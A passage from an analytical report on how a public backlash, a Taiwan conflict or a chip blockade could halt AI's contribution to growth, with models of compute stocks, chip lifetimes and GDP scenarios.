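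A fall of 28% would be slightly worse than the one in 2022, when the S&P 500 lost about a quarter of its value between January and October but the economy still grew. Share prices reflect expected profits, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much output would drop. In the same model, AI companies' revenue falls by only 2% in 2028 and then grows again, because people keep using existing AI systems. These losses would still give shareholders, pension funds and AI companies a strong reason to lobby against a pause or for a weaker one.

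### Would a backlash come too late?

According to one argument, a backlash could never keep AI's contribution to growth at zero, because people resist a technology hardest when it takes their jobs. By the time AI has taken enough jobs to turn most voters against it, it must already be doing a large share of the economy's work. Suppose AI does 5% of all work at almost no cost, and the people who used to do that work have found other jobs. Output is then about 5% higher. A halt at that point would prevent further gains but leave most of the 5% in place.

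The argument has a gap, because the gain depends on displaced workers finding new jobs. If they stay unemployed, their old employers make more profit but produce no more than before. Anger is likely to be greatest when displaced workers can't find other work. Threshing machines, for example, caused fewer riots near manufacturing towns, where other work was available. A strong backlash could therefore come after large job losses but before a large rise in output.

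Voters may also act out of fear before either has happened. Most Americans already want AI to slow down, though its measured effect on productivity is still small. Hunter names seven places, including Oshkosh in Wisconsin and Grand County in Utah, that passed moratoria or other restrictions on data centres when no project was under way or proposed. Germany decided to close its reactors after an accident in Japan, and Europeans kept modified crops out of their fields without waiting for anyone to fall ill. An AI accident that killed many people could change opinion just as quickly, and the heads of some AI companies have already told the public that the danger is real.

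Public fear of AI has so far been effective where voters had to give up little. It has not yet had to overcome a presidential veto, a stock market crash and the suspicion that China would continue developing AI. If it overcame these obstacles, development could halt before AI had added much to growth, though firms could still keep adopting the models available by then unless governments also restricted their use.

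## How a conflict over Taiwan would cut the supply of AI chips

A war over Taiwan could do more to stop the growth of installed compute than a financial crash or public opposition, because Taiwanese factories make nearly all the chips that train frontier models. China claims the island, a self-governing democracy, and has never ruled out taking it by force.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI chips but do not manufacture them. They send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can print with it (Pham and Scholten, 2026, *The Chain of Peace*). Each wafer goes through more than a thousand steps, which take three months or longer.

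An AI chip also needs fast memory. Manufacturers stack memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea. In the next step, called advanced packaging, a factory mounts the processor and several memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. Other companies then put the packaged chips into servers.

| Step | Taiwan's share | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
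| EUV machines | None | None; ASML is the only supplier |
| Leading-edge chips | About 90% | TSMC in Arizona, Samsung, Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | Small | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in Japan |
| Advanced packaging for AI chips | Nearly all | Amkor in South Korea, Intel in the US |
| AI servers | Taiwanese companies build about 90%, many of them abroad | Plants in Mexico and Texas, often Taiwanese-owned |

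Even production steps outside Taiwan can depend on the island. SK Hynix buys the bottom chip of its newest memory stacks from TSMC. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to Sherry Hsiao in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. OpenAI also chose TSMC to make Jalapeño, its first custom chip.

Samsung and Intel are the only other companies with comparable manufacturing processes. Samsung agreed in 2025 to make AI chips for Tesla in Texas. Intel began using its most advanced process in Arizona the same year, mainly to make its own products. Nvidia could not switch its current designs to them quickly, because engineers fit each design to one manufacturer's process, and adapting it to another usually takes a year or more.

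China's largest chip maker, SMIC, produces AI chips for Huawei. Export controls prevent it from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it uses an older type that needs more steps and produces more defective chips. Its output would help Chinese AI companies in a war, but American companies probably could not rely on buying it.

### What Arizona can make

TSMC's first plant near Phoenix has made chips with a 4-nanometre process since late 2024, including Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips since 2025. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips need a 3-nanometre process, which TSMC plans to start using at its second Arizona plant in 2027. A third plant is due to make more advanced chips by around the end of the decade. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, cites a New York Times report that TSMC is spending $250 billion on ten American plants. The company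 expects about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips to be in Arizona once the plants are finished.

The existing plant could matter more in an emergency than its size suggests. TSMC designed it to process about 20,000 wafers a month. A wafer holds roughly 60 processors as large as those in a Blackwell chip, and each Blackwell chip contains two. If two thirds of the processors worked, the plant could supply enough for

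20,000 × 60 × ⅔ ÷ 2 = 400,000

It could make nearly five million Blackwell chips a year, but it would have to stop making chips for phones and everything else, and it would still need memory from South Korea.

Chips made in Arizona would also need to be packaged, and TSMC has so far relied on Taiwan for that. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a large plant in Arizona that is due to start production in early 2028. TSMC plans its own packaging plants there, but they are unlikely to be ready sooner. Until then, a blockade could leave American companies with finished wafers and too few places to turn them into usable chips. South Korean and Intel plants could package some of them after adapting their equipment.

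President Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao doubts the plants can make a meaningful difference soon enough, partly because Arizona is short of workers and water. TSMC's schedule supports her doubts, since by 2029 it will have only begun to build up production of its most advanced chips there.

### Four ways to cut off the island

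In a *customs quarantine*, the Chinese coast guard would order ships bound for Taiwan to submit to inspection, and would present this as law enforcement. In a *blockade*, the Chinese navy and air force would stop traffic by force, which is an act of war. China could also fire missiles at ports, airfields and power stations without landing troops, or it could invade.

| Action | What it would interrupt | When chip production would suffer |
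|---|---|---|
| Customs quarantine | Some ships, and flights if China inspects them too | Perhaps never; within weeks if fuel ships turn back |
| Blockade | Fuel, chemicals, spare parts and most exports | Within weeks |
| Missile campaign | Power, ports and airports, and possibly the factories | Within hours or days |
| Invasion | All of these, plus staff and foreign support | Almost at once, and perhaps for good |

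These categories overlap. The Irish Times' *Taiwan prepares for war, but China has other options* (2026) describes a "blockade by fire", which could cut off the island's supplies while limiting the disruption to other countries. A few missiles fired near the main ports might be enough, because shipping companies and their insurers would probably stay away.

Chip exports are easier to protect than fuel imports because they can leave by air. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes and costs around $3 million, so a freight plane carrying 100 tonnes could take some $200 million worth. A quarantine that affected only ships would barely delay these exports. But Taiwan needs five or six tankers of liquefied natural gas a week, each carrying about 70,000 tonnes, which is more than any airlift could deliver.

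### Fuel and electricity

Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy and closed its last nuclear reactor in 2025. Gas produces nearly half of its electricity and coal about a third. In *Lights Out?* (2025), a series of war games at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham estimated that without new deliveries Taiwan would run out of gas after about ten days and coal after seven weeks.

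A partial interruption would take longer to work. If S is the number of days that the stored gas would last without deliveries, and a is the fraction of normal deliveries that still arrive, the stock lasts

S/(1 − a)

days. With S at 10, it lasts 20 days if half of the tankers get through and 40 days if three quarters do. Taiwan could stretch it further by burning more coal and rationing electricity. Even a quarantine could therefore stop the chip factories if it frightened away enough gas tankers for long enough.

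TSMC's factories could keep running for a while after the gas ran out. TSMC uses roughly 9% of Taiwan's electricity, so with about half of the normal supply left, the government would have to give it a little under a fifth of what remained. Once the coal had run out too, less than a fifth of the normal supply would be left, and TSMC would need about half of that. Hospitals, water pumps and the army would also need power, and much of it would come from solar panels, which produce nothing at night. Chip production would therefore probably fall within weeks and stop within about two months, unless convoys brought in more fuel.

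### Damage, lost staff and lost servicing

Chip factories can recover quickly from a brief interruption. After a powerful earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment working again within ten hours. Longer power cuts do more harm. When a winter storm cut the electricity to Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the factory took more than a month to return to normal, and the outage affected about 71,000 wafers.

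Missiles could be far worse, even if none hit the most valuable machines. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so a nearby explosion that let smoke into the filtered rooms could spoil all the wafers inside. TSMC's most advanced factories are also concentrated on Taiwan's west coast, which faces China.

Even an undamaged factory would need its engineers, some of whom might flee, join the army or refuse to work for an occupying force. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, much of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in what a small number of people know. China would find it hard to win their cooperation or rebuild such a workforce after a war.

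The factories also need constant foreign support. Pham and Scholten note that the design software comes from the United States, South Korea and Europe, and the specialist chemicals from Japan. ASML's engineers maintain the EUV machines and replace their parts. In 2022 TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said that an invasion would make the company's factories inoperable because they depend on live connections with foreign suppliers. ASML has reportedly told Dutch officials that it could disable its machines remotely. So even if China captured the factories intact, it would be unlikely to make many leading-edge chips in them.

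### How likely is an invasion?

ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies, judged in its annual threat assessment in March that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. It also said Chinese officials recognise that a landing would be extremely difficult and carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened.

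This sounded more reassuring than the Pentagon's view a few months before. In late 2025, the Pentagon believed that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027, according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The two judgements are compatible, because an army can prepare for a war its government has not decided to start.

American officials have since become more confident that China will not invade Taiwan in 2027, but not about the years after it. In October, current and former officials told Reuters that an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Anti-corruption purges have delayed China's military preparations and left its top military commission with two active members, down from seven. Beijing also wants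 to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election brings in a friendlier government. One official said that 2028 "becomes pretty sporty" if President Lai Ching-te wins again.

The purges may also have removed an obstacle to war. Hõbepappel (2026), in *Where There Is No Will*, thinks an attack is unlikely while the commission is so depleted. But he raises the possibility that Xi Jinping dismissed his top general, Zhang Youxia, because Zhang considered an immediate attack infeasible and preferred a deadline of 2035.

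Surveys of experts give much higher figures, over longer periods. TaiwanPlus' *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036* reports that 70% of nearly 450 specialists surveyed expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 65% a year earlier and 50% the year before that. That is the share of respondents who thought an attack likely, not the probability of one. If every respondent thought the chance was 55%, all of them would count as expecting an attack. The survey dates from autumn 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026), so the respondents did not know about the newer American assessments.

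Traders on Polymarket, a forecasting market where people bet real money, put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 at 13% in late July 2026, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* In May, the price on the play-money site Manifold implied a 32% chance of a full-scale invasion before 2030 (Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*). Spread evenly over the time left, these probabilities come to about 9% and 10% a year. Together they imply a risk of roughly 12% a year in 2028 and 2029, which fits the officials' view that the danger rises after 2027.

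The Polymarket price probably overstates the risk. Someone who bet against an invasion in July paid 87 cents for a chance of receiving a dollar 17 months later. If the true chance of an invasion was 7%, that bet would earn about 5% a year on average, roughly what an American government bond paid. Traders who believed the chance was 7% would therefore have had little reason to push the price any lower, unless the site paid interest on their money. Forecasters on the site Metaculus, who don't stake money, gave a 10% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2028 when they answered casens (2022), in *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*

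### The chance of a blockade

None of these market prices covers a blockade without an invasion. ODNI's published judgement about 2027 doesn't either, and the Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, criticised that omission. A blockade needs fewer troops than a landing, and China could call it off if it went badly. USCC's *Chapter 11* (2025), a report by a commission that advises the US Congress on China, concluded that new ships and frequent exercises around the island had made China better able to start either a blockade or an invasion with little warning.

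In July 2026 US senator Tammy Duckworth said an economic blockade in 2028 might be more likely than a full-scale invasion, and that China could present it as a matter of maritime safety (Focus Taiwan's *Duckworth warns China may opt for economic blockade of Taiwan in 2028* (2026)). The LessWrong post also found that market probabilities were higher for limited conflicts than for an invasion. Hõbepappel doubts that a blockade would be easy, arguing that the Chinese army, navy and air force have not yet adopted the joint training they would need for a blockade or an invasion.

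The chance of some kind of blockade should be at least close to the chance of an invasion, since China would almost certainly try to isolate the island before or during a landing. How much higher it is depends largely on what counts as a blockade. Experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations rated a "cross-strait crisis" in 2026 at least 50% likely, but such a crisis could happen without stopping any ships. They also gave 28 of the 30 possible conflicts in the survey at least a 50% chance of happening within a year, so their answers are better for comparing dangers than for estimating how often they happen.

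The length of a blockade would affect the supply of chips more than what it was called. A five-day quarantine might delay a few shipments, but one that kept gas tankers away for two months could stop nearly all production on the island without China firing a shot.

### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan and abroad believe that chips make a war less likely. According to this *silicon shield* argument, China and the United States both need Taiwan's factories, so China has a reason not to attack and the United States has a reason to defend the island.

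Pham and Scholten think this explanation puts too much weight on TSMC. If TSMC could make chips without foreign help, they argue, its factories would give China a reason to invade, because China could seize them and take the lead in chip making. But a captured chip factory, unlike a captured oil field, stops working when foreign companies withhold parts, software and chemicals. They think China is deterred by its inability to control the supply chain behind TSMC. In support, they cite their own research on trade and conflict, which finds that what countries trade matters more than how much, and that goods nobody else can supply deter war best.

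Their argument explains well why seizing the factories would gain China little, but it explains less well why China would not attack for other reasons. Hsiao points out that Beijing wanted to control Taiwan long before advanced AI existed, and that Xi has tied his legacy to unification. China also did not invade in the decades before TSMC was founded in 1987, so the lack of a war since then is not strong evidence that chips prevented one.

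The shield may also be weakening. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that dependence on trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect the trade to continue. Export controls have already cut China off from the best AI chips and from EUV machines. Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made at foreign factories, including TSMC's. As China learns to make more of its own chips, it has less to lose from a war.

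TSMC's American factories could also affect Washington's willingness to defend Taiwan. If Arizona could one day supply most of the chips American companies need, the United States would have less reason to fight for the island. Goldstein fears instead that TSMC's investment will act like "a large bribe" and draw the United States into a war with a nuclear power. He argues that guarding chip factories is not a good enough reason to intervene. Both effects are possible, but at different times. For the next few years Arizona will still depend on Taiwan for packaging, engineers and new processes, so the investment gives Washington more to protect without making it independent of Taiwan. The risk that the United States loses interest arises mainly in the 2030s.

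### How the AI race might change the calculation

AI has so far raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, according to Hsiao. American AI companies cannot expand as planned without Taiwanese factories, while China is already preparing to do without them. This gives Washington a stronger reason to deter an attack. But since his visit to Beijing in May, Trump has held back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion and called it a "negotiating chip".

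The AI race could also give Beijing a new motive for attacking. Suppose American companies buy ten times as many AI chips as Chinese companies do, and get 90% of them from Taiwan, while Chinese companies get 30% of theirs there. If Taiwan's production stopped, American supply would fall from 10 units to 1 and Chinese supply from 1 unit to 0.7, so American companies would be getting less than one and a half times as many new chips as Chinese companies. A Chinese government that expected advanced AI to give the United States lasting military dominance might value that change highly, even if it never captured a working factory.

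The strength of that motive is uncertain. The LessWrong post argues that the United States might preserve much of its lead in computing power, because it would keep the chips it had already installed and could stop selling any to China. Chinese AI companies have also been catching up, and Hsiao writes that the American lead is generally believed to be a matter of months. A government that expects to catch up soon has less reason to risk a war. China would be most tempted to attack for this reason if it believed both that AI would soon decide the balance of power and that it was losing the AI race.

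A war could just as easily start for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an election result or a collision between ships. The LessWrong post criticises AI forecasters for usually assuming that a war over Taiwan would be about AI, and for leaving other wars out of their predictions. AI could still make a war worse once it had begun, because leaders who came to see AI as decisive might attack the other side's chip factories and data centres, including those far from Taiwan.

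China might blockade Taiwan or seize some of its outlying islands, then offer to restore chip exports in return for looser export controls or access to TSMC's technology. A US government that saw AI chips mainly as a product to sell might accept such a settlement. The supply of chips would then recover, and China would gain some of the technology that an invasion would probably have destroyed.

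## AI and the economy after a chip cutoff

A war or long blockade would stop most new AI chips from arriving, but the chips already in data centres outside Taiwan would keep running. The amount of AI people could still use would depend on how long those chips lasted and how many new ones factories elsewhere could make.

### A model of installed compute

Let S be installed compute at the start of a year, r the share of it that fails or that owners retire during the year, and N the computing power of the new chips. Installed compute a year later is

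S × (1 − r) + N

Take a stock of 100 units, a retirement rate of 10% and 210 new units. The stock then triples:

100 × 0.9 + 210 = 300

If a conflict removes 90% of new supply, only 21 units arrive and the stock reaches 111. If it removes all new supply, the stock falls to 90. Either way, growth nearly stops, and the industry ends the year with less than 40% of the computing power it expected.

Over several years, the remaining tenth of supply makes a large difference. If 21 new units arrive and 10% of the stock is retired each year, the stock moves towards N/r = 21/0.10 = 210 units, the level at which new chips just replace old ones. That is more than twice the starting stock.

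| Years after the cutoff | 10% retired a year, all supply lost | 10% retired, 90% lost | A third retired, all supply lost | A third retired, 90% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 111 | 67 | 88 |
| 3 | 73 | 130 | 30 | 74 |
| 5 | 59 | 145 | 13 | 68 |

### Current stocks and chip lifetimes

The tripling in the example matches the pace of 2025. By the end of that year, chip makers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the total tripled again in 2026, it is now about 60 million. Without a conflict, another year like that would bring the total to 180 million. If 90% of new supply were lost, the total would reach 67 million, and if all new supply were lost, it would fall to 54 million. Growth may be slower, though. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected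 only 100 million by December 2027.

If TSMC's existing Arizona plant made only AI chips and other factories supplied none, the supply of new computing power would be about 90% below what another tripling requires. The plant could make nearly five million Blackwell chips a year, each with a little over twice the computing power of an H100. Together they would equal about 11 million H100s, or 9% of the 126 million required. The usable supply could be much lower until Arizona has packaging plants. Chinese production would add little, since Huawei supplied about 3% of the computing power that the five largest sellers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi.

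Computing power in use would keep growing for some months after the last shipment, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, or 12 million if installation takes six months. Installing the rest would have raised the amount in use by 25% to 67%, provided the data centres had enough electricity.

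The retirement rate is harder to estimate. The investor Michael Burry accuses large technology companies of overstating how long their chips last, which he thinks will hide $176 billion of costs between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). He puts a chip's realistic life at two or three years, while Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six, according to SpaceDaily. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues for one to three years because the technology changes quickly.

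Much of this dispute is about when a chip stops being profitable, which can be long before it stops working. A data centre with limited electricity earns more by replacing an old chip with one that does more work per watt, as Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains. After a cutoff there would be few better chips to install, so owners would keep the old ones.

Physical failures are less common. SpaceDaily cites a study by Meta that found an annual failure rate of 9%, but a failure that interrupts a training run does not always destroy the chip. According to Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia made from 2020 to 2024. Google says it runs eight-year-old chips at full capacity. A retirement rate of 10% is therefore reasonable for a cutoff, though it could rise if spare parts from Taiwan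 ran out too.

A steady rate of loss may still be misleading for later years, because most of the chips are so new. If every chip lasted exactly five years and the stock had been tripling every year, only 11% of it would disappear in the first three years after a cutoff, another 22% in the fourth year and the remaining two thirds in the fifth.

### Who would get the remaining computing power

Running a trained model requires no new chips, so Claude Code and its rivals would still write code the day after a blockade began. But demand has been growing along with supply, and companies would soon have to ration access.

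Much of the rationing would happen through higher prices. The cost of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, even though supply was growing very fast. With almost no new supply, it would probably rise much further. Companies could pay much more for AI programming tools and still save money. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI saved about 32% of developer costs, while the tools cost 5% to 6%, so their price could rise nearly sixfold before the average saving disappeared. Free chatbots and generated videos would probably be among the first uses to shrink.

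Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Unless governments intervened after a cutoff, these five companies would largely decide who could use it. They could favour their own products over those of customers who rent from them.

AI developers would also have to choose between serving users and improving their models. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If demand from users doubled and OpenAI met all of it without raising prices or running its models more efficiently, it would have no computing power left for research. A company short of money would be tempted to serve users at the expense of research, but it would fall behind any rival that kept training.

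The leading developers could put off this choice for a while by outbidding everyone else for chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, out of 16 million then running. Taking over all the rest would have increased their computing power 2.6-fold. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power every year, and if all the leading developers grew at that pace, they would use up the available chips in about eight months.

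### Slower progress and continued adoption

AI progress would slow sharply, but a cutoff alone probably wouldn't halt it. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100s could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, and several laboratories already have more than that. They could no longer make each new model several times larger than the last, but they could train models of today's size with better methods.

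On the estimates discussed earlier, better algorithms alone would double METR's time horizons roughly every 285 days instead of every 131. The real pace would probably be slower, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Laboratories have some room to protect their experiments. In 2024, experiments took most of OpenAI's research computing power and final training runs took less, so the company could cancel a large run and use the chips to test ideas.

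Players in simulated conflicts have expected American companies to suffer a severe setback. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes a series of AI strategy games. In about a third of the most recent ones, China acted against Taiwan mainly because of computing power, and its military seized TSMC's factories. Western companies fell well behind, and China sometimes gained by restarting production. Such games reflect what the players think is plausible, but it is doubtful that China would gain this way, because captured factories would still need foreign parts and willing engineers.

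*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also predicts that an invasion of Taiwan would damage AI in the West much more than in China, and warns that the West would lose access to new AI chips. The warning about access is now too strong, since TSMC makes some AI chips in Arizona. China would lose a smaller share of its supply, but it makes so few AI chips that it would take years to catch up with the stock in American data centres.

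Firms could also keep adopting today's models. In the earlier adoption example, the share of suitable work done with AI rises from 25% to 75% in eight years, so AI does three times as much work. If no new chips arrived and 10% of the old ones failed each year, 43% of the chips would be left after eight years, and each would have to do seven times as much work. In Tadepalli's model, efficiency improves about ninefold in eight years even if research effort stops growing. If the computing needed to run models fell that quickly too, the remaining chips could just handle the work, with little capacity left for training.

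If a third of the chips failed each year, each remaining chip would have to do 77 times as much work, and adoption would stall. Today's models would therefore stop spreading only if the cutoff lasted for many years, chips wore out quickly and factories elsewhere replaced very few of them.

### From 20 months to 15 years

Published estimates of the recovery time range from 20 months to 15 years, but these two figures measure different things. The LessWrong post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites both.

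The shorter figure, twenty months, is an estimate of how long other firms would need to catch up with TSMC. The post attributes it to a report but doesn't give the assumptions behind it. Twenty months is plausible for the first AI chips from a new manufacturer. CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* points out that one company's logic chips are not direct substitutes for another's. If Nvidia needed a year to adapt its designs and three months to have the wafers made, about five months would remain for packaging, testing and fixing defects.

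Samsung or Intel could match TSMC's technology long before either could match Taiwan's output. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) forecasts a delay of years, partly because factories elsewhere would have no free capacity. Governments could free some capacity by ordering plants to make AI chips instead of phone chips, but not quickly. American officials and companies that took part in an exercise for RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* generally found no good short-term options.

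The 15-year figure comes from ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, a 2022 podcast interview. According to its introduction, if Taiwan's chip industry were destroyed, global production "would fall to early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". The introduction includes no calculation to support this. In the interview, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, was somewhat less pessimistic. He said new factories would take at least a few years, and that without Taiwan's engineers the industry would be "a decade behind, at least".

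Losing Taiwan would not be nearly enough to reduce chip output to the level of the early 2000s. Bloomberg Economics estimates that Taiwan makes 62% of the most advanced logic chips and 31% of the less advanced ones, so the rest of the world would still make far more than the whole world did twenty-five years ago. Shortages of materials would also have to disrupt factories elsewhere, and the damage would have to last more than a decade. Bloomberg's estimate also predates TSMC's production in Arizona. The company is opening its next plant there sooner than planned, according to Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (2025). Some Taiwanese engineers already work in Arizona, and others might escape during a war.

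How long recovery took would depend mostly on what survived. These are rough judgements from the evidence above:

| What survives in Taiwan | Time until supply recovers |
|---|---|
| Factories and staff | Some months after the blockade ends |
| Many engineers, but not the factories | About two years for the first replacement chips, and five or more for the former volume |
| Neither | About a decade |

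Even a 15-year chip cutoff would not necessarily end AI. In the model, if 90% of new supply were missing for that long and 10% of chips failed each year, the stock of chips would still grow from 100 to 187. If no new chips arrived at all, it would fall to 21.

Companies could also replace some of the missing supply with chips from older factories. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason thought that training a frontier model on older types of chip would cost perhaps 10 to 20 times as much as on the newest ones, or less. That would be too expensive for most companies but not for a government.

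### Bloomberg's five scenarios

The broader economy would suffer much sooner. In 2026 Bloomberg Economics modelled five possible futures for the Taiwan Strait: a war between the United States and China, a blockade, rising tensions, no change and a reconciliation. It considers rising tensions the most likely and gives war and a total blockade a low probability.

| First-year effect on GDP | War | Blockade | Rising tensions |
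|---|---|---|---|
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% | −0.2% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% | −0.2% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% | −0.6% |
| Taiwan | −40% | −12.5% | Not given |

A war over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, a larger shock than the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic. South Korea's GDP would fall by 23% and Japan's by 14.7%. Reconciliation would bring China, Taiwan and the United States a modest gain.

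For simplicity, Bloomberg assumes that the war and the blockade each last a year, although it thinks either would probably be shorter. That may make its estimates too high. But they exclude nuclear weapons, attacks on the American or Chinese mainland, and the loss of Chinese minerals and magnets, any of which would make a war more costly.

### How much of the loss is due to chips

Bloomberg's estimates combine three kinds of damage, with different assumptions for each.

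| Assumption | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced electronics | Falls by 60% | Falls by 75% outside China |
| Output of cars and other goods with older chips | Falls by 30% | Falls by 65% outside China |
| Trade between the US and China | 50% tariffs | Stops |
| Tariffs between China and US allies | 25% | 50% |
| Expected swings in share prices | Rise by two standard deviations | Rise by five |

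In the war scenario, damage to ports also disrupts shipping. Bloomberg counts only the larger of the chip and trade losses in each industry, so the two cannot be added together.

Industries that use the chips directly produce 5.3% of world output. A blockade would cut their output by 30% to 60%, which by a rough calculation would lower world GDP by 1.6% to 3.2%. Their suppliers would then lose business too. Steel makers, for example, would sell less if car factories closed. Bloomberg attributes most of the blockade's total cost, 5.3% of world GDP, to chips, and less to trade.

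In a war, the direct loss from missing chips is at most 75% of that 5.3%, or about 4% of world GDP, and probably well below that, because manufacturing in China falls by only 30%. More than half of the 9.6% loss must therefore come from suppliers' lost business, trade, shipping and financial markets.

AI would account for a small part of the direct damage. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Even if all of that spending stopped, the direct loss would be about a tenth of the loss Bloomberg expects from a war over Taiwan. Most of the missing chips would have gone into phones, cars and other machines.

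A market crash could increase AI's part in the economic damage. Eyck Freymann, who studies a possible conflict over Taiwan, told Fox News that losing advanced chips would end "the whole AI trade" and risk a chain of failures like the one after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. Bloomberg warns that its model may understate the effect of a market crash.

### Other estimates

Rhodium Group, a research firm, put the cost of a blockade at $2 trillion, according to Fortune (2023). Bloomberg's estimate is higher, at about $5.9 trillion, partly because Rhodium left out sanctions and any military response.

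A confidential 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association predicted that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11%, according to World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk*, which carries a New York Times investigation. That is more than three times Bloomberg's estimate for a blockade. The difference depends largely on whether firms can keep working without a few missing parts. Bloomberg assumes that output in chip-using industries falls in proportion to the supply of chips. It says a war would cost more than 15% of world GDP if those industries stopped altogether.

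The chip shortage during the pandemic offers a check on Bloomberg's estimate for a blockade. ChinaTalk cites Goldman Sachs's estimate that a 20% shortage of chips would reduce GDP growth by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If the effect scales in proportion, a 60% shortage would reduce growth by 1.5 to 3 points, close to Bloomberg's 3.2% for the United States. But the damage could grow faster than the shortage. A car maker can limit its losses in a small shortage by building its most profitable models first, but it can't do that when it has almost no chips.

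### Negative growth with a positive contribution from AI

Suppose the American economy would grow by 2% in a peaceful year without AI, and wider use of existing models adds 0.25 percentage points. A war that costs 6.6% of GDP then brings growth to about

2 + 0.25 − 6.6 = −4.35%

Without AI, the economy would have shrunk by 4.6%. Total growth is far below zero, while AI's contribution is still 0.25 points.

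A collapse in data-centre construction could reverse that result for a year. If spending on American-made buildings, equipment and software for AI were 0.6% of GDP and fell by half, growth would be 0.3 percentage points lower. AI's total contribution would then be −0.05 points, even though people were using it more. Cancelled orders for imported chips would not add to this loss, because imports do not count towards American GDP. Once construction stopped falling, wider use would make the contribution positive again.

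The war's effect on growth would also be temporary unless the damage kept increasing. If trade and chip production recovered, the economy would grow faster than usual for a few years. To cancel a decade of 2% annual growth, a war would have to leave output about 18% below its prewar path at the end of the decade, nearly three times the first-year loss that Bloomberg expects for the United States.

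### Would governments spend more on AI?

A war could also speed up AI by leading governments to spend far more on it. *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a question on a forecasting site, asks whether "massive military R&D" would outweigh the damage to the chip supply. One commenter replied that such a war would probably be too short for the extra spending to make up for that damage.

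In the first year or two, money would do little to relieve the shortage. If the world's factories could make only a tenth of the usual number of AI chips, doubling the budget for chips would mostly raise their price. A government could take computing power from advertising systems, video services and other civilian users, but only once. It could also pay for research on algorithms and bring rival laboratories together, although the laboratories would still compete for the same chips.

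The argument for wartime spending is stronger over a longer period. Japan's conquests in 1942 cut the United States off from about 90% of its natural rubber. The government paid for synthetic rubber plants, and output rose from about 8,000 tonnes in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. Chip factories are harder to build, and only ASML can supply the EUV machines they need. But Intel, Samsung and TSMC's American branch know how to make advanced chips, so unlimited money and priority access to equipment could shorten the recovery by years.

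The LessWrong post points out that the war could destroy these gains. If the two sides did enough damage to each other's chip factories and data centres, progress would slow further despite the extra money.

Military spending could also improve AI without much benefit to the rest of the economy. If the armed forces took half of the computing power to train better models for intelligence and weapons, frontier models might keep improving while businesses paid more for older ones. The extra spending would count towards GDP, and Bloomberg expects China's military spending to reduce the damage to its economy. But such spending would do little for productivity in offices and factories until civilians could use the new models.

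## How likely each kind of zero is

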